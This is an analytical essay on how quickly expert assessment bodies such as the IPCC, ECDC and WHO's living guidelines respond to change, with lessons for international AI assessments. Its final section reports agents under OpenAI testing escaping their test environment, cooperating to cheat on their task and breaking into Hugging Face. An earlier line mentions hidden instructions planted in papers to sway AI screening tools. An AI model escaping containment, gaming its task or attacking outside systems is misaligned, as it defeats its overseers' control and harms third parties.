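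Because the subject was narrower, the 74 authors had less to read. They drew on more than 6,000 publications, less than half as many as the science volume cites. But they received 42,001 comments from 796 experts and 65 governments, or about 570 per author, compared with almost 400 for the science volume. The report also far exceeded its outline, which allowed for up to 225 pages. Carbon Brief puts each of that cycle's three special reports at around 600 to 900 pages.

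The invitation named the year, which seems to have helped a great deal. In 2016, governments scheduled the approval session for the last week of September 2018, and it took place one week late. By contrast, nobody outside the panel set a date for the seventh assessment, and the dispute over it has already lasted three years.

An early announcement also gave researchers time to produce evidence. Few studies had looked closely at 1.5°C before 2015, and the IPCC records that scientists around the world responded to the invitation with new work. They had almost two years, because the report could use papers submitted to a journal by 1 November 2017 and accepted by 15 May 2018. The report came out a little under five months after the acceptance deadline, but even the newest study had been submitted at least 11 months before the release. An AI panel that announced its questions well ahead might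 get studies it would otherwise lack, though the models in those studies would no longer be the latest.

Governments kept their usual control over the content and used it early, at the outline stage. Glen Peters, a climate researcher in Oslo, compared the outline from the Bangkok session with the scientists' draft and found that the missing material concerned "increasing ambition, policy, institutions" (Climate Home News, *UN approves plans for new IPCC global warming report*). At the final session, more than 500 people from over 130 countries negotiated through the last night (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018*, 2018).

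### A narrow subject can still be slow

The cities report shows that a special report can also arrive very late. According to the British government's notice of the *IPCC Special Report on Climate Change and Cities Second Order Draft*, the panel decided in April 2016 to write the report, but assigned it to the next assessment cycle. The scoping meeting took place in April 2024, according to Future Earth, a research network. Governments are due to receive the final draft on 11 December 2026 and to approve the summary in March 2027, almost 11 years after the panel's decision.

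Most of that time went to waiting for the next cycle, but the work is also slower than it was for the 1.5°C report. The authors have more time to write, perhaps because this report has no outside deadline, while the comment periods are almost the same length.

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which assesses the state of nature much as the IPCC assesses the climate, has a formal fast track. Governments commissioned a fast-track assessment of pollinators and food production in December 2013 and approved it about 26 months later, in February 2016. The IPCC's 1.5°C report took about as long from outline to approval. Two years may be about the fastest that a report of this kind can be produced if governments must approve it.

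Two years is too long for a special report on frontier AI, because the finished report would address questions that governments had asked about much weaker systems. A special report would suit a subject that changes more slowly, such as AI in schools.

### Could special reports replace full assessments?

Before the Istanbul session in January 2024, an IPCC working paper described an option called a "special report gallery", which would have replaced the three volumes of the seventh assessment with about four special reports. Carbon Brief reports that nearly all the governments that commented wanted to keep the volumes. The panel kept them, with the cities report as the cycle's only special report.

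The time saved on each report would have been modest. The working paper estimated that a special report would take three to three and a half years and a volume about four, although AR6's science volume took nearly six. The main gain would have been that governments received a new report every year or so. Lisa Schipper, a geographer at the University of Bonn, told Carbon Brief that a series of special reports would have given countries "continuous input for decision-making". The working paper warned that such a series would leave much of the literature unassessed.

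Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had said there would be lots of special reports only "over my dead body", because they take time and money from the main work. His objection is strong if special reports are added to the main volumes, but much weaker if they replace the volumes, since the working paper predicted that the gallery would put less strain on authors than the option closest to what governments chose.

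Skea also said the panel could have served the 2028 global stocktake by writing one more special report in time for it and letting the volumes follow later. Governments preferred to speed up the volumes instead. In hindsight the special report looks like the safer choice, because at the Sofia session in August 2024 the panel agreed a complete timetable for the cities report but not for the volumes. However, a special report aimed at the stocktake might have provoked the same dispute.

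### Three months for a workshop report

In 2020, governments were asking how the loss of nature affects the risk of pandemics because of COVID-19. IPBES had no assessment on that question close to ready, and it needed a faster process than its fast track. It held an online workshop from 27 to 31 July and published the report on 29 October, 90 days after the workshop ended.

The organisation's elected officers and expert panel could authorise the workshop without waiting for the plenary, the meeting of all member governments. The workshop's participants wrote the report. It went through several rounds of internal review and one external peer review, according to the executive summary from IPBES (2021). The report therefore did not go through a plenary decision on the outline, the usual government review or the approval session.

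IPBES (2020) published the workshop report with a notice that the plenary had not reviewed, endorsed or approved any of its conclusions, and that it was only "supporting material" for those writing other IPBES assessments. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, says the report was used mainly to plan the "nexus" assessment, which covers the links between biodiversity, water, food and health. Governments approved the nexus assessment in December 2024, more than four years after the workshop report came out.

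The UN Environment Programme also publishes rapid response assessments, on subjects such as wildfires, without line-by-line approval. Reports like these suit questions that will still matter in a year, but not the ones health ministries faced in the spring of 2020, when they needed answers within a week.

### Answers within days

The US National Academies set up a standing committee on emerging infections at the request of the White House science office and the federal health department. It first met on 11 March 2020. Three days later it published its first "rapid expert consultation", on whether severe illness among young adults in Italy meant the pattern of COVID-19 had changed. It published another the next day, on how long the virus survives on surfaces, and one on social distancing four days after that.

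The committee completed 11 consultations within a month of its first meeting and only four more by the end of January 2021. Its chair, Harvey Fineberg, had expected this slowdown. In an introduction to the collected papers, the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats*, he wrote that later questions would take "weeks to months rather than hours to days". Outside reviewers still read each consultation, on an accelerated schedule, and three senior academics made sure that the authors considered their comments. But the committee answered narrow questions from publicly available evidence and did not carry out the longer studies for which the Academies are known.

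The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), an EU agency, is quicker still. *Operational guidance on rapid risk assessment methodology* (Morgan, Kirkbride and Said, 2011), which ECDC commissioned, gives the usual time for a rapid risk assessment as 24 to 48 hours after an incident is verified. For comparison, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization allows two weeks in its *Technical guidelines on rapid risk assessment for animal health threats* (2021).

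*Operational tool on rapid risk assessment methodology* (Kohlenberg, Beer and Brusin, 2019) describes ECDC's current method. A response team first defines the question, such as the risk to pregnant women in one region. It collects facts about the outbreak from a checklist, then searches the literature, usually starting with review articles. The lead expert grades the evidence as good, satisfactory or unsatisfactory, depending on how likely further research is to change it. The team then follows decision trees to rate the probability of infection and the impact of the disease, and uses a grid to combine the two ratings into one level of risk.

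This method leaves out the full systematic review that a slower assessment would include. Kohlenberg and colleagues accept this loss but add safeguards. The team should have at least two or three sources that agree and should record every gap in the evidence. If it cannot answer a question in a decision tree, it should choose the branch that leads to a higher risk level.

| Assessment | What starts it | Time taken | Review | Government approval |
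|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC special report (1.5°C) | Invitation from the parties to the climate convention | 34 months | Two outside rounds, then government comments | Line by line |
| IPBES workshop report (pandemics) | Decision by IPBES's officers and expert panel | 3 months from workshop to publication | Several internal rounds, one external | None |
| National Academies consultation | Request from federal agencies | First one 3 days after the committee first met | Accelerated outside review | None |
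| ECDC rapid risk assessment | Verified health threat | Usually 1 to 2 days | Lead expert grades the evidence, outside experts advise if possible | None |

The biggest drop in time, from almost three years to three months, is between reports that governments approve and reports they don't. Approval doesn't explain the whole drop. The line-by-line session for the 1.5°C report lasted six days, and the government comments and preparation before it took four months. The shorter reports also have fewer authors to choose and much less text to read.

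### When ECDC called the risk low

ECDC published its first assessment of the new coronavirus in early January 2020, a week after China reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan. It rated the chance of the disease reaching the EU as low, because there was no sign that people were infecting one another and nobody had found a case outside China. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2024) describes what happened next.

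| Date (2020) | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 January | First confirmed cases in the EU |
| 31 January | ECDC moves to the highest level of its own emergency plan |
| 14 February | ECDC rates the risk to people in Europe as "currently low" |
| 21 February | First local transmission in the EU, in Italy |
| Start of March | ECDC rates the risk as low to moderate |
| 9 March | Italy declares a national lockdown |
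| 12 March | ECDC calls for "immediate targeted action" |

ECDC corrected itself by publishing a new edition of the same document. This was routine for the agency. By August 2018 it had published the 22nd update of its assessment of MERS, another coronavirus (*ECDC's latest publications*, 2018), and in the first quarter of 2020 it updated its COVID-19 assessments about every ten days. A slower body could not have withdrawn the February rating before the first wave was over. Still, the correction came 27 days after that rating and three days after Italy's lockdown, too late to warn the Italian government.

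ECDC's updates in March 2020 came ten days apart. If infections double every three days, they grow about tenfold in that time, which is about as much as AI time horizons now grow in a year. Relative to the speed of change, ECDC's updates were therefore no more frequent than an annual report on frontier AI.

The January assessment also treated the lack of evidence that people were infecting one another as a reason for a low rating, although the agency's own method calls for a higher risk rating when an answer is unknown. The auditors note that most national centres, including the American one, also underestimated the disease at first. Still, a rule that raises the rating for unknowns does little good if assessors can treat a lack of evidence as an answer.

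The wording "currently low" made things worse because it gave no sign of ECDC's concern about what might happen next. By 14 February ECDC had spent two weeks at its highest emergency level, so its managers clearly thought the situation could become serious. An agency can reasonably prepare for an event it thinks unlikely, but a minister who read only the rating would not have known about that concern.

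Nauta, Christiansen and colleagues (2025), most of them at Denmark's national institute for infectious diseases, applied ECDC's tool to two earlier assessments, of influenza and mpox. In *Towards more transparent risk assessment of communicable diseases*, they report faults in the method that apply to this case. They could not always tell whether "probability" meant the chance that a disease would enter a country or the chance that a person would catch it. The decision trees also relied on words such as "likely" and "significant", which experts understood differently.

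Their institute now states a population and a period in every question, and its experts answer with ranges of numbers. In a trial on mpox, they expected that 5 to 250 of the roughly 5,000 people most at risk would fall ill within two months. They advise against describing a risk with one word such as "low". An honest range for Europe in February 2020 would have run from very few deaths to a very large number, and its width would have been a warning in itself. The Danish method also has weak points. They set the boundaries between "low" and "high" impact by discussion, and they ran the mpox trial as an exercise, without the original team of disease experts.

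### Did anyone use the advice?

The European auditors interviewed officials from eight national health agencies, and most found ECDC's guidance very useful, particularly for countries with fewer scientists of their own. Some thought it came too late or was too vague to act on. ECDC published guidance on face masks and contact tracing only in April and May 2020, after several countries had written their own. Even prompt advice did not always change policy. In July 2020 ECDC advised that travel restrictions within Europe were not an efficient way to slow the virus, but most EU governments kept imposing them.

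Speed could not make up for poor data. ECDC published weekly maps that coloured each region by its infection rate, as EU governments had asked. But countries tested people and counted deaths in different ways, so the colours were not comparable, and most governments did not use the maps for their decisions. Companies and institutes that test AI models also use different methods, so a weekly chart of their results could mislead people in the same way.

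I found no independent evaluation of the American consultations. The National Academies' annual report on the standing committee (2022) calls them "profoundly useful and impactful", but the Academies were judging their own work. *Informing Decisionmakers in Real Time*, in Issues in Science and Technology, was also written by people who were involved. The list of consultations shows that the committee was willing to revise its work. On 27 March 2020, only 12 days after the first version, it updated its advice on surfaces and incubation and added caveats about the studies behind it.

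### What makes a quick start possible

The IPCC needed three months to choose authors for the 1.5°C report. ECDC avoids this step by keeping lists of experts it can call. Morgan and colleagues recommend that each entry include the person's qualifications, funding and possible conflicts of interest, so that nobody has to check them during an outbreak. The National Academies had to recruit a committee first, but its 27 members then took on one question after another and brought in outsiders when they lacked the right knowledge. An AI panel would probably need to bring in outsiders often, because a new kind of incident may require expertise that nobody thought to list.

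A fixed template also saves time because ECDC's teams do not have to decide what to ask about an outbreak, how to grade a study or how to lay out the result. They can also compare a new assessment with the last one line by line. But any fault in the template recurs in every assessment, as the Danish group found with the word "probability", so somebody has to test it between emergencies.

Somebody must also have the authority to start an assessment. Governments took ten months to approve an outline after the invitation to write the 1.5°C report. IPBES's officers could call their workshop at once because governments had already agreed to the rules for workshops, much as the ozone treaty's parties agreed in advance to be bound by adjustments. But the officers can only call workshops that support work the plenary has already approved. The UN's AI panel can issue thematic briefs between its annual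 reports, and did so after an incident involving AI agents in 2026.

Formal authority to decide is not enough to make a response fast. ECDC's emergency plan gave one manager the power to decide, but the auditors found that the manager often had to consult the whole management team, even on day-to-day matters. Eleven people held the post in two and a half years. The agency had also not decided in advance which work it would drop in a crisis. Most of its scientists moved to COVID-19 work at the peak, and it postponed or cancelled about 35% of the tasks it had planned for 2020. If a body relies on the same few people for rapid assessments and its main report, each rapid assessment will delay the main report.

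A fast report also needs to be clearly labelled as provisional. Fineberg called each consultation a "snapshot" of what was known at one moment, and IPBES displayed its disclaimer prominently. Such labels protect governments, which have not agreed to the findings, and make it less embarrassing for experts to change their minds. They are less useful to people who hear the conclusion second-hand, which is how most people heard that the risk was low. It is safer to include the limits in the conclusion itself. For an AI incident, that would mean stating which model versions the experts examined, when the tests were run and how long the experts expect their judgement to hold.

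## Can a review be kept continuously up to date, and can AI help?

A rapid assessment describes the evidence at one moment, so researchers have to start again when the evidence changes. In a living review, they keep searching after they publish and revise the text when important new studies appear. Medical researchers developed the method, and the COVID-19 pandemic tested it severely.

### How quickly medical reviews go out of date

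A systematic review looks for every study on a question, using a method set out in advance, and often pools the results statistically. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 such reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published between 1995 and 2005. They counted a review as out of date once newer trials changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of an effect by at least half. They also counted new information about harm or anything else that would affect a doctor's decision.

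They estimated that 15% of the reviews were out of date within one year of publication, 23% within two years and half within 5.5 years. For 7%, the important new evidence already existed when the review came out. If the risk were the same every year, a median of 5.5 years would mean 12% went out of date within one year and 22% within two. The estimates are close to that, so a new review seems to have no safe period, and its publishers have to watch for new evidence from the start.

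Reviews begin to age before they are published. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication* examined 300 reviews from 2009 to 2011 and found a median of eight months between the last search and publication, a longer lag than the IPCC's. In fields with many publications, reviews may stay current for a median of just under three years, according to *Systematic online living evidence summaries*. The same paper reports that a search repeated three years after a review of animal studies of nerve pain found 11,000 new publications to screen.

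With that much work waiting, many teams never update their reviews. In *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at 8,477 reviews in the Cochrane Library, a leading medical collection. They found that 64% had never been updated, and that the median gap between updates for the rest was almost five years. Some of these reviews probably needed no update because no important new research had appeared, but a reader can't tell which ones.

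### How a living review works

Cochrane (2019), the network behind that library, recommends a living review only if the question matters for a decision, the current answer is uncertain, and new studies are likely to change it. Many questions about frontier AI would qualify, but those whose answers change slowly, such as chipmakers' market shares, probably would not.

The team starts with a complete, up-to-date review and a protocol that sets the rules for all later work. It then searches the main databases and trial registers every month, and at least two people screen the results.

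The team can publish a new version when new evidence is likely to change the conclusions, rather than after every study. If it expects many studies, it can publish on a fixed schedule instead, such as every four months. To find out whether a study matters, the team can try to predict its effect or add the data and run the analysis again. Nobody has established how large a change has to be to justify a new version. *Interventions for myopia control in children* is updated only when the size or direction of an effect changes, or when confidence in the effect does. The protocol *Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease* combines searches every six months with extra updates after a pivotal trial or a major regulatory approval. An AI panel could similarly publish a version every quarter and an extra one after a major model release.

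A rule of this kind also limits false positives. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive* that each time a team repeats an analysis, it has another chance of finding a significant result by luck. At the usual 5% threshold, five independent tests would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Successive updates share most of their data, so the true figure is lower, but still above 5%.

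Between versions, Cochrane's authors post a short monthly note on whether they have found relevant studies and whether an update is coming. A full new version goes through the usual editorial process, but editors can recruit in advance reviewers who agree to stay for about a year. An AI panel could easily copy the monthly note to warn people when a figure they were about to use had changed.

The team should also state in the protocol when it will stop updating the review. *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting standard, lists several possible reasons to stop: the evidence has become conclusive, users have lost interest, researchers expect no new studies, or the money has run out.

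Many teams stop updating their living reviews without announcing it. Heron and colleagues found 97 self-described living reviews of COVID-19, of which only 34 had ever been updated. None clearly stated that it had ended. Several teams had also duplicated one another's work. For example, four reviews covered the accuracy of rapid antigen tests.

Heron's own team, which studied infections without symptoms, shows how this can happen. Its first search, in March 2020, found 89 records to screen, and its fourth, in February 2021, found 4,213. The core team of seven could not keep up and recruited 20 volunteers. Sixteen months passed between the fourth and fifth versions of the review. A government that funds a living assessment of AI should therefore budget for a literature that may grow many times over within a year.

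### WHO's guideline on COVID-19 treatments

A living guideline adds advice to a living review. The World Health Organization (WHO) set one up in 2020 with a standing panel of clinicians, patients and specialists in research methods. A nonprofit foundation called MAGIC coordinated the reviews that the panel used.

The first version dealt with corticosteroids, cheap drugs that reduce inflammation. According to WHO's *Corticosteroids for COVID-19* (2020), the preliminary report of the RECOVERY trial on 22 June 2020 prompted the work. WHO issued its advice 72 days later, on 2 September, and strongly recommended the drugs for patients with severe or critical illness. In the meantime, it worked with the investigators of seven trials to pool their results, so that the advice did not depend on RECOVERY alone.

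The second version took half as long. On 15 October 2020 the Solidarity trial released results on the antiviral drug remdesivir as a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. On 20 November, 36 days later, WHO advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients. The panel made this a weak recommendation and explained that the evidence did not prove the drug ineffective, according to *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19*. That caution was wise, because by the fourteenth version the panel conditionally recommended remdesivir for severe illness, according to Agarwal, Agoritsas and colleagues in *Therapeutics for COVID-19*.

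WHO's *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) lists 14 versions from September 2020 to November 2023 and the current one from August 2025. The first 13 came out an average of 72 days apart. The 14th came ten months later, and the current one 21 months after that. In principle, a living guideline should slow down like this as the evidence settles, although a shortage of staff or money would produce the same pattern.

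WHO's early pace would also be about right for frontier AI. If a body needs 36 days to turn a result into a finding and publishes every 72 days, its newest evidence is never more than 108 days old. The time horizons METR measures now double in about that time, so the body's capability figures would stay within a factor of about two of current values.

### Different speeds for different findings

Australia's national COVID-19 guideline was faster still. *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* (McDonald and Turner, 2024) describes how one information specialist checked journals, preprints and alerts every morning, and the evidence team met at 9:30 to divide up the work. The group published 74 versions in just over three years, about one every two weeks. According to *Care for adults with COVID‐19*, it could change its advice within days of a major study.

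This was manageable partly because the guideline covered only patient care, so most of its evidence came from randomised trials, which are easy to find because databases label them. For other questions, the team relied on living reviews by groups it trusted. AI research has no equivalent label, so a panel would have to search preprints, company reports and test results that describe similar work in different terms.

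The Australian team also had to use evidence before journals had checked it. Of the 129 studies in the guideline's first year, 61 appeared as preprints. The team removed several studies of hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin after other scientists found problems with the methods, and it subscribed to alerts about retractions. A panel on AI would need its own checks on company reports, because a company can change a web page without telling anyone.

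Most advice did not need such close attention. McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, studied 1,182 recommendations from NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England. Half lasted at least 739 days before being updated or withdrawn. Among recommendations on drugs, however, half lasted 335 days or less, and a quarter lasted 161 days or less. NICE can replace one recommendation without reopening the whole guideline, and it published updates an average of 29 days after deciding on them. A panel assessing AI could likewise replace the findings that go out of date fastest, such as those on cyberattacks, without revising the rest.

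### Yearly climate indicators

Climate scientists already update some of the IPCC's most important numbers between its reports. Their yearly Indicators of Global Climate Change cover greenhouse gas emissions, human-caused warming and the remaining carbon budget (the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without passing a given temperature limit), among other quantities. The researchers stay close to the IPCC's methods, so changes in the numbers mostly reflect new data. They do not need the IPCC's approval, so a dispute over the IPCC's calendar cannot delay them, but governments have not agreed to the figures.

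This arrangement works because the IPCC has already settled what to measure and how. For AI, a full report could choose a small set of measures and a separate team could update them. The team would have to replace some of them often, as models reached the maximum score on each test.

### Where AI can help

The IPCC cited about 60% of indexed climate studies in its first assessment and around 15% in its sixth, according to *The role of artificial intelligence in climate change scientific assessments* (Al Khourdajie, 2025). The share may have fallen partly because authors chose better papers, but they may also have missed important ones. Al Khourdajie, an IPCC author, describes the work stage by stage. Experts still choose the question. AI can search by meaning instead of exact words, which finds papers that use unfamiliar terms. For screening, experts label a sample of papers as relevant or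 irrelevant, and a program trained on that sample sorts the rest. Other programs group papers by topic and show where research is missing.

He would not go as far as letting AI write the synthesis, because he thinks current tools cannot judge the quality of a study or weigh conflicting results. They also tend to drop the wording that tells readers how confident the authors are. Linking a chatbot to the original report reduces factual errors, but he thinks the technology inherently lacks real understanding.

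The essay's argument about understanding, made in September 2025, is less convincing now, given what models have since done in mathematics. Its practical warning is still more convincing, because leading models fell short on Epoch AI's real research tasks as late as November 2026, and those tasks are closer to an assessor's work than mathematics problems are.

An assessment body that adopts a screening tool also needs to measure the share of relevant studies the tool finds, rather than how often it is right overall. Heron's team screened 8,238 records over five searches, and the latest version of its review included 146 studies. A program that rejected every record would have been right 98% of the time but found none of those studies. A tool that found 95% of them would have missed about seven, which might not matter unless one of the seven was the largest study.

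A slow assessment body would still be slow if AI helped it read faster. Writing and revising took 34 of the 70 months the IPCC spent on its last science volume. If AI had halved that time, the volume would still have taken 53 months, because planning, choosing authors and consulting governments would have taken as long as before. A living review should benefit more, since searching and screening make up much of its routine work. But Li and colleagues are less sure that AI will speed up updates than that it will speed up new reviews, because someone has to fit the new evidence into the old synthesis and reconsider the conclusions.

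### Will people accept an assessment that used AI?

Buck, Al Khourdajie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Four scenarios for an IPCC navigating Artificial Intelligence* that the answer depends on how society comes to see AI. They describe four possible futures up to about 2030, which differ in how much people trust AI and how much of the work it does.

| Scenario | Trust in AI | Automation | Main problem for the IPCC |
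|---|---|---|---|
| Rise of the agents | High | High | Authors become checkers of AI work, and human approval looks outdated |
| Superior truth machine | High | Low | Outsiders use AI to produce rival versions of the report |
| Anticipatory resistance | Low | Low | Authors have too much to read but risk their credibility if they use AI |
| Public backlash | Low | High | Critics use any sign of AI to discredit the report |

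The scenarios are thought experiments, and Buck and colleagues attach no probabilities to them. They argue mainly that the IPCC's process also builds agreement among scientists and governments, and that a machine could write an equally accurate text without building that agreement.

A ban would have drawbacks too. Buck and colleagues cite a survey in which scientists who were not native English speakers needed 91% more time to read papers in English and 51% more to write them. AI translation could help these scientists participate more fully, so banning it might make an assessment less legitimate in their countries. Any comprehensive IPCC policy on AI would also need consensus among its governments, which have been unable to agree on a timetable since 2024. Meanwhile, Al Khourdajie thinks many scientists are probably already using public AI tools on their own, without common rules.

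### When the panel uses the systems it judges

Buck and colleagues suggest that the IPCC could partner with a major AI provider such as OpenAI or Google, though they also foresee accusations of "corporate capture". The IPCC could probably withstand such accusations because it does not assess AI companies. But a similar partnership would make a panel on AI depend on a company whose safety claims it has to judge.

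Even without a partnership, a model might summarise its maker's research more favourably than a rival's. If the panel sent a draft through the company's servers, the company could also learn what the panel had written about it. An author could hide instructions in a paper to make an AI screening tool rank it higher than it deserved.

Al Khourdajie proposes safeguards for the IPCC that would also suit an AI panel. He says the body should have written rules for choosing and testing tools, record how it used them, and state clearly which decisions belong to experts, including judging studies, combining their findings and setting levels of confidence. He also distinguishes between producing an analysis with AI and assessing one published by others. A panel that only assessed published analyses would not have to run the tools itself, but its members would need enough technical knowledge to find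 faults in those analyses.

An AI panel should probably go further, for example by giving the same papers to models from rival companies and having people examine every disagreement. For confidential drafts, it could run a model with public weights on its own computers, even if that model was weaker. It would also have to repeat its tests whenever a provider changed the model. Rival models may all share a bias, as may competing engineers on the ozone treaty's technology panel. Models trained on much the same text could miss the same study, so people would still need to check a random sample of the papers that every model rejected.

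### Missing studies

After 14 versions, WHO's panel still had no accurate way to predict which patients with mild illness would end up in hospital. It also had so little evidence on what patients wanted that it polled its own members on what patients would consider important. More frequent searches would not have helped, because the studies did not exist.

The same will happen with AI whenever a company has not tested for a risk or keeps the results to itself. Frequent updates could even hide the gap, since new benchmark scores appear every week and a report full of them may look thorough. In its work on corticosteroids, WHO approached the investigators of seven trials directly and got pooled results sooner than if it had waited for each team to publish, but those teams had already started treating patients. An AI panel could likewise ask independent testers for early results if the testers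 had access to the models and had begun the tests.

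## How have the international AI assessments coped with the pace so far?

Both international AI assessments publish a main report about once a year and short papers on single subjects in between, rather than a living review. The International AI Safety Report has published two of these short papers, called Key Updates, and the UN panel has published two, called thematic briefs. These are enough to judge roughly how quickly an international group of experts can respond when AI changes.

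### The Safety Report and its Key Updates

The Safety Report series began after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Bengio and colleagues describe its purpose as supporting an "internationally shared scientific understanding" of advanced AI. After an interim version in 2024, the first full edition came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, in time for one in India, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release carried by the Australian news agency AAP. The summits set deadlines that nobody inside the project can move, much as the invitation to write the 1.5°C report did.

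In autumn 2025 the team added the two Key Updates. Bengio said in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* that the aim was to "continually provide decision-makers around the world with timely updates" before the next full edition.

| Publication | Date | Days since the one before | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edition | 29 January 2025 | – | Capabilities, risks and safeguards |
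| First Key Update | 15 October 2025 | 259 | Capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | 25 November 2025 | 41 | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second edition | 3 February 2026 | 70 | Capabilities, risks and safeguards |

The two updates helped less than they could have because both came late in the year. An official who relied on the series got nothing new for more than eight months (259 days) and then three publications in 16 weeks. At the current doubling time of 3.6 months, a measure of AI capability grows about fivefold in 259 days. If the team had spread the two updates evenly over the year, the longest gap would have been about four months, in which such a measure slightly more than doubles.

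Spacing the updates evenly would not have fully solved the problem, because they covered different subjects. Someone who wanted the latest on safeguards had to wait 300 days, and the October update did not shorten that wait.

The second update reported that the number of AI companies adopting risk management frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, although nobody could yet tell how well the frameworks worked. The February edition covered the subject again, so readers of the update learned of the trend ten weeks early, a small gain for a finding about company policies. The October update was probably more useful, because it came 16 weeks before the full edition and covered a subject that changes much faster.

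### Who writes the Safety Report and who decides

More than 100 experts contribute, but the writers decide the final text, and the government nominees on the advisory panel cannot block any of it. The nominating countries include China but not the United States.

The *International AI Safety Report*'s Second Key Update (2025) lists a small secretariat of 13 people. Eight work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five at Mila, a research institute in Quebec. The British Crown owns the copyright. One government, the UK's, is therefore heavily involved in producing the report, though it has no formal power over the findings.

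Other governments can take part without causing delays. Australia's representative on the advisory panel was Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, and four Australian civil society and industry groups also contributed. The Australian Department of Industry then published the paper on the government's website (*Second key update*, 2025). This involves governments much less than the IPCC's line-by-line approval does, but it gives officials someone in their own country who knows the text and can explain it.

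### Since February 2026

Bengio pledged continued support for independent assessments of this kind at a session with digital ministers on 20 February 2026, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Since then, no further Key Update or date for a third edition seems to have appeared. The Australian Department of Industry still counted two updates on a page last revised in June 2026. On the 2025 schedule, the next update would have come out around 20 October.

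The newest evidence in the series is about a year old, so its capability figures could be too low by a factor of ten.

The gap is a pity because the February session got the subject right. When asked what had changed since the first edition, Bengio pointed to AI agents that work for long periods, hold passwords and other credentials, use the internet and interact with one another, all with less human oversight. About three months later, agents at OpenAI began to do roughly what he had worried about. The UN panel wrote the international assessment of what happened.

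### Three months to a first report

The UN General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 with resolution 79/325. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. They must produce an annual report for a UN meeting called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and may issue thematic briefs when they see fit.

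The resolution limits the panel to civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes this to exclude autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military. The limit will be hard to apply in practice, because a model that helps find software flaws is as useful to an army as to a company.

Appointing the members took almost six months, until February 2026. They first met in March and published their preliminary report on 1 July, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. The process took ten months from the resolution, about half as long as the IPCC's first assessment, and the members had only about three of those months to work.

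The panel's members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, or over four times a week. They elected two co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Staff from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing and answered to the panel on matters of content. Officials from several UN agencies, including those for telecommunications, human rights and culture, served as rapporteurs.

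The main thing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gave up was outside review. Its account of those three months mentions none, and it presents the report as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts". The IPCC consults outside experts before it publishes. Reversing that order saves a great deal of time, but it left governments in Geneva discussing findings that few people outside the panel had critically examined.

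The panel also kept the report short for its range. The report covers seven fields, from computer science to child safety, with fewer than 400 references, a small fraction of the number the IPCC's last science volume cites for a single field. It is rightly called "preliminary", since the panel listed areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including the effect of AI on jobs and whether existing governance measures work.

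At the launch, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised a first comprehensive report in 2027. The web page for its *Preliminary Report* ties the next annual report to the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The page offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. A fast schedule also leaves less time for translation, and missing translations matter most to the governments with the fewest experts of their own.

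### The Hugging Face incident

In the week of 20 July 2026, news broke that AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's staff had not directed the agents and for several days did not know what had happened, according to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*.

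| Date (2026) | Event | Weeks after the news broke |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI staff see early signs | – |
| 1 July | UN panel publishes its preliminary report | – |
| Week of 20 July | The incident becomes public | 0 |
| 27 July | Companies announce an alliance to build open-source security tools | 1 |
| 26 August | OpenAI's technical report and METR's investigation | 5 |
| 21 September | UN panel's thematic brief | 9 |

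The activity lasted from May into July, so it was under way when the panel warned on 1 July that nobody could guarantee agents would follow instructions. By then, some people at OpenAI had seen evidence for this warning that the panel had not. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company noticed models escaping their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue.

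Industry acted within days. On 24 July, many large technology companies signed an open letter urging the US government not to ban models with public weights, and by the following Monday dozens of firms led by Nvidia had formed their alliance. Perrigo explains that many people feared such models, thought to be three to six months behind the best closed ones, would soon be capable of similar attacks. To contribute to that dispute, an international panel would have needed to comment in the first week.

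The detailed evidence took five weeks. Two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to Jackson and Ford's summary in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026), the investigation found that around 1,200 agents had cooperated in trying to cheat on their assigned task, about 700 had joined the attack, and OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. Jackson and Ford were at least as worried by the investigation's limits as by its findings.

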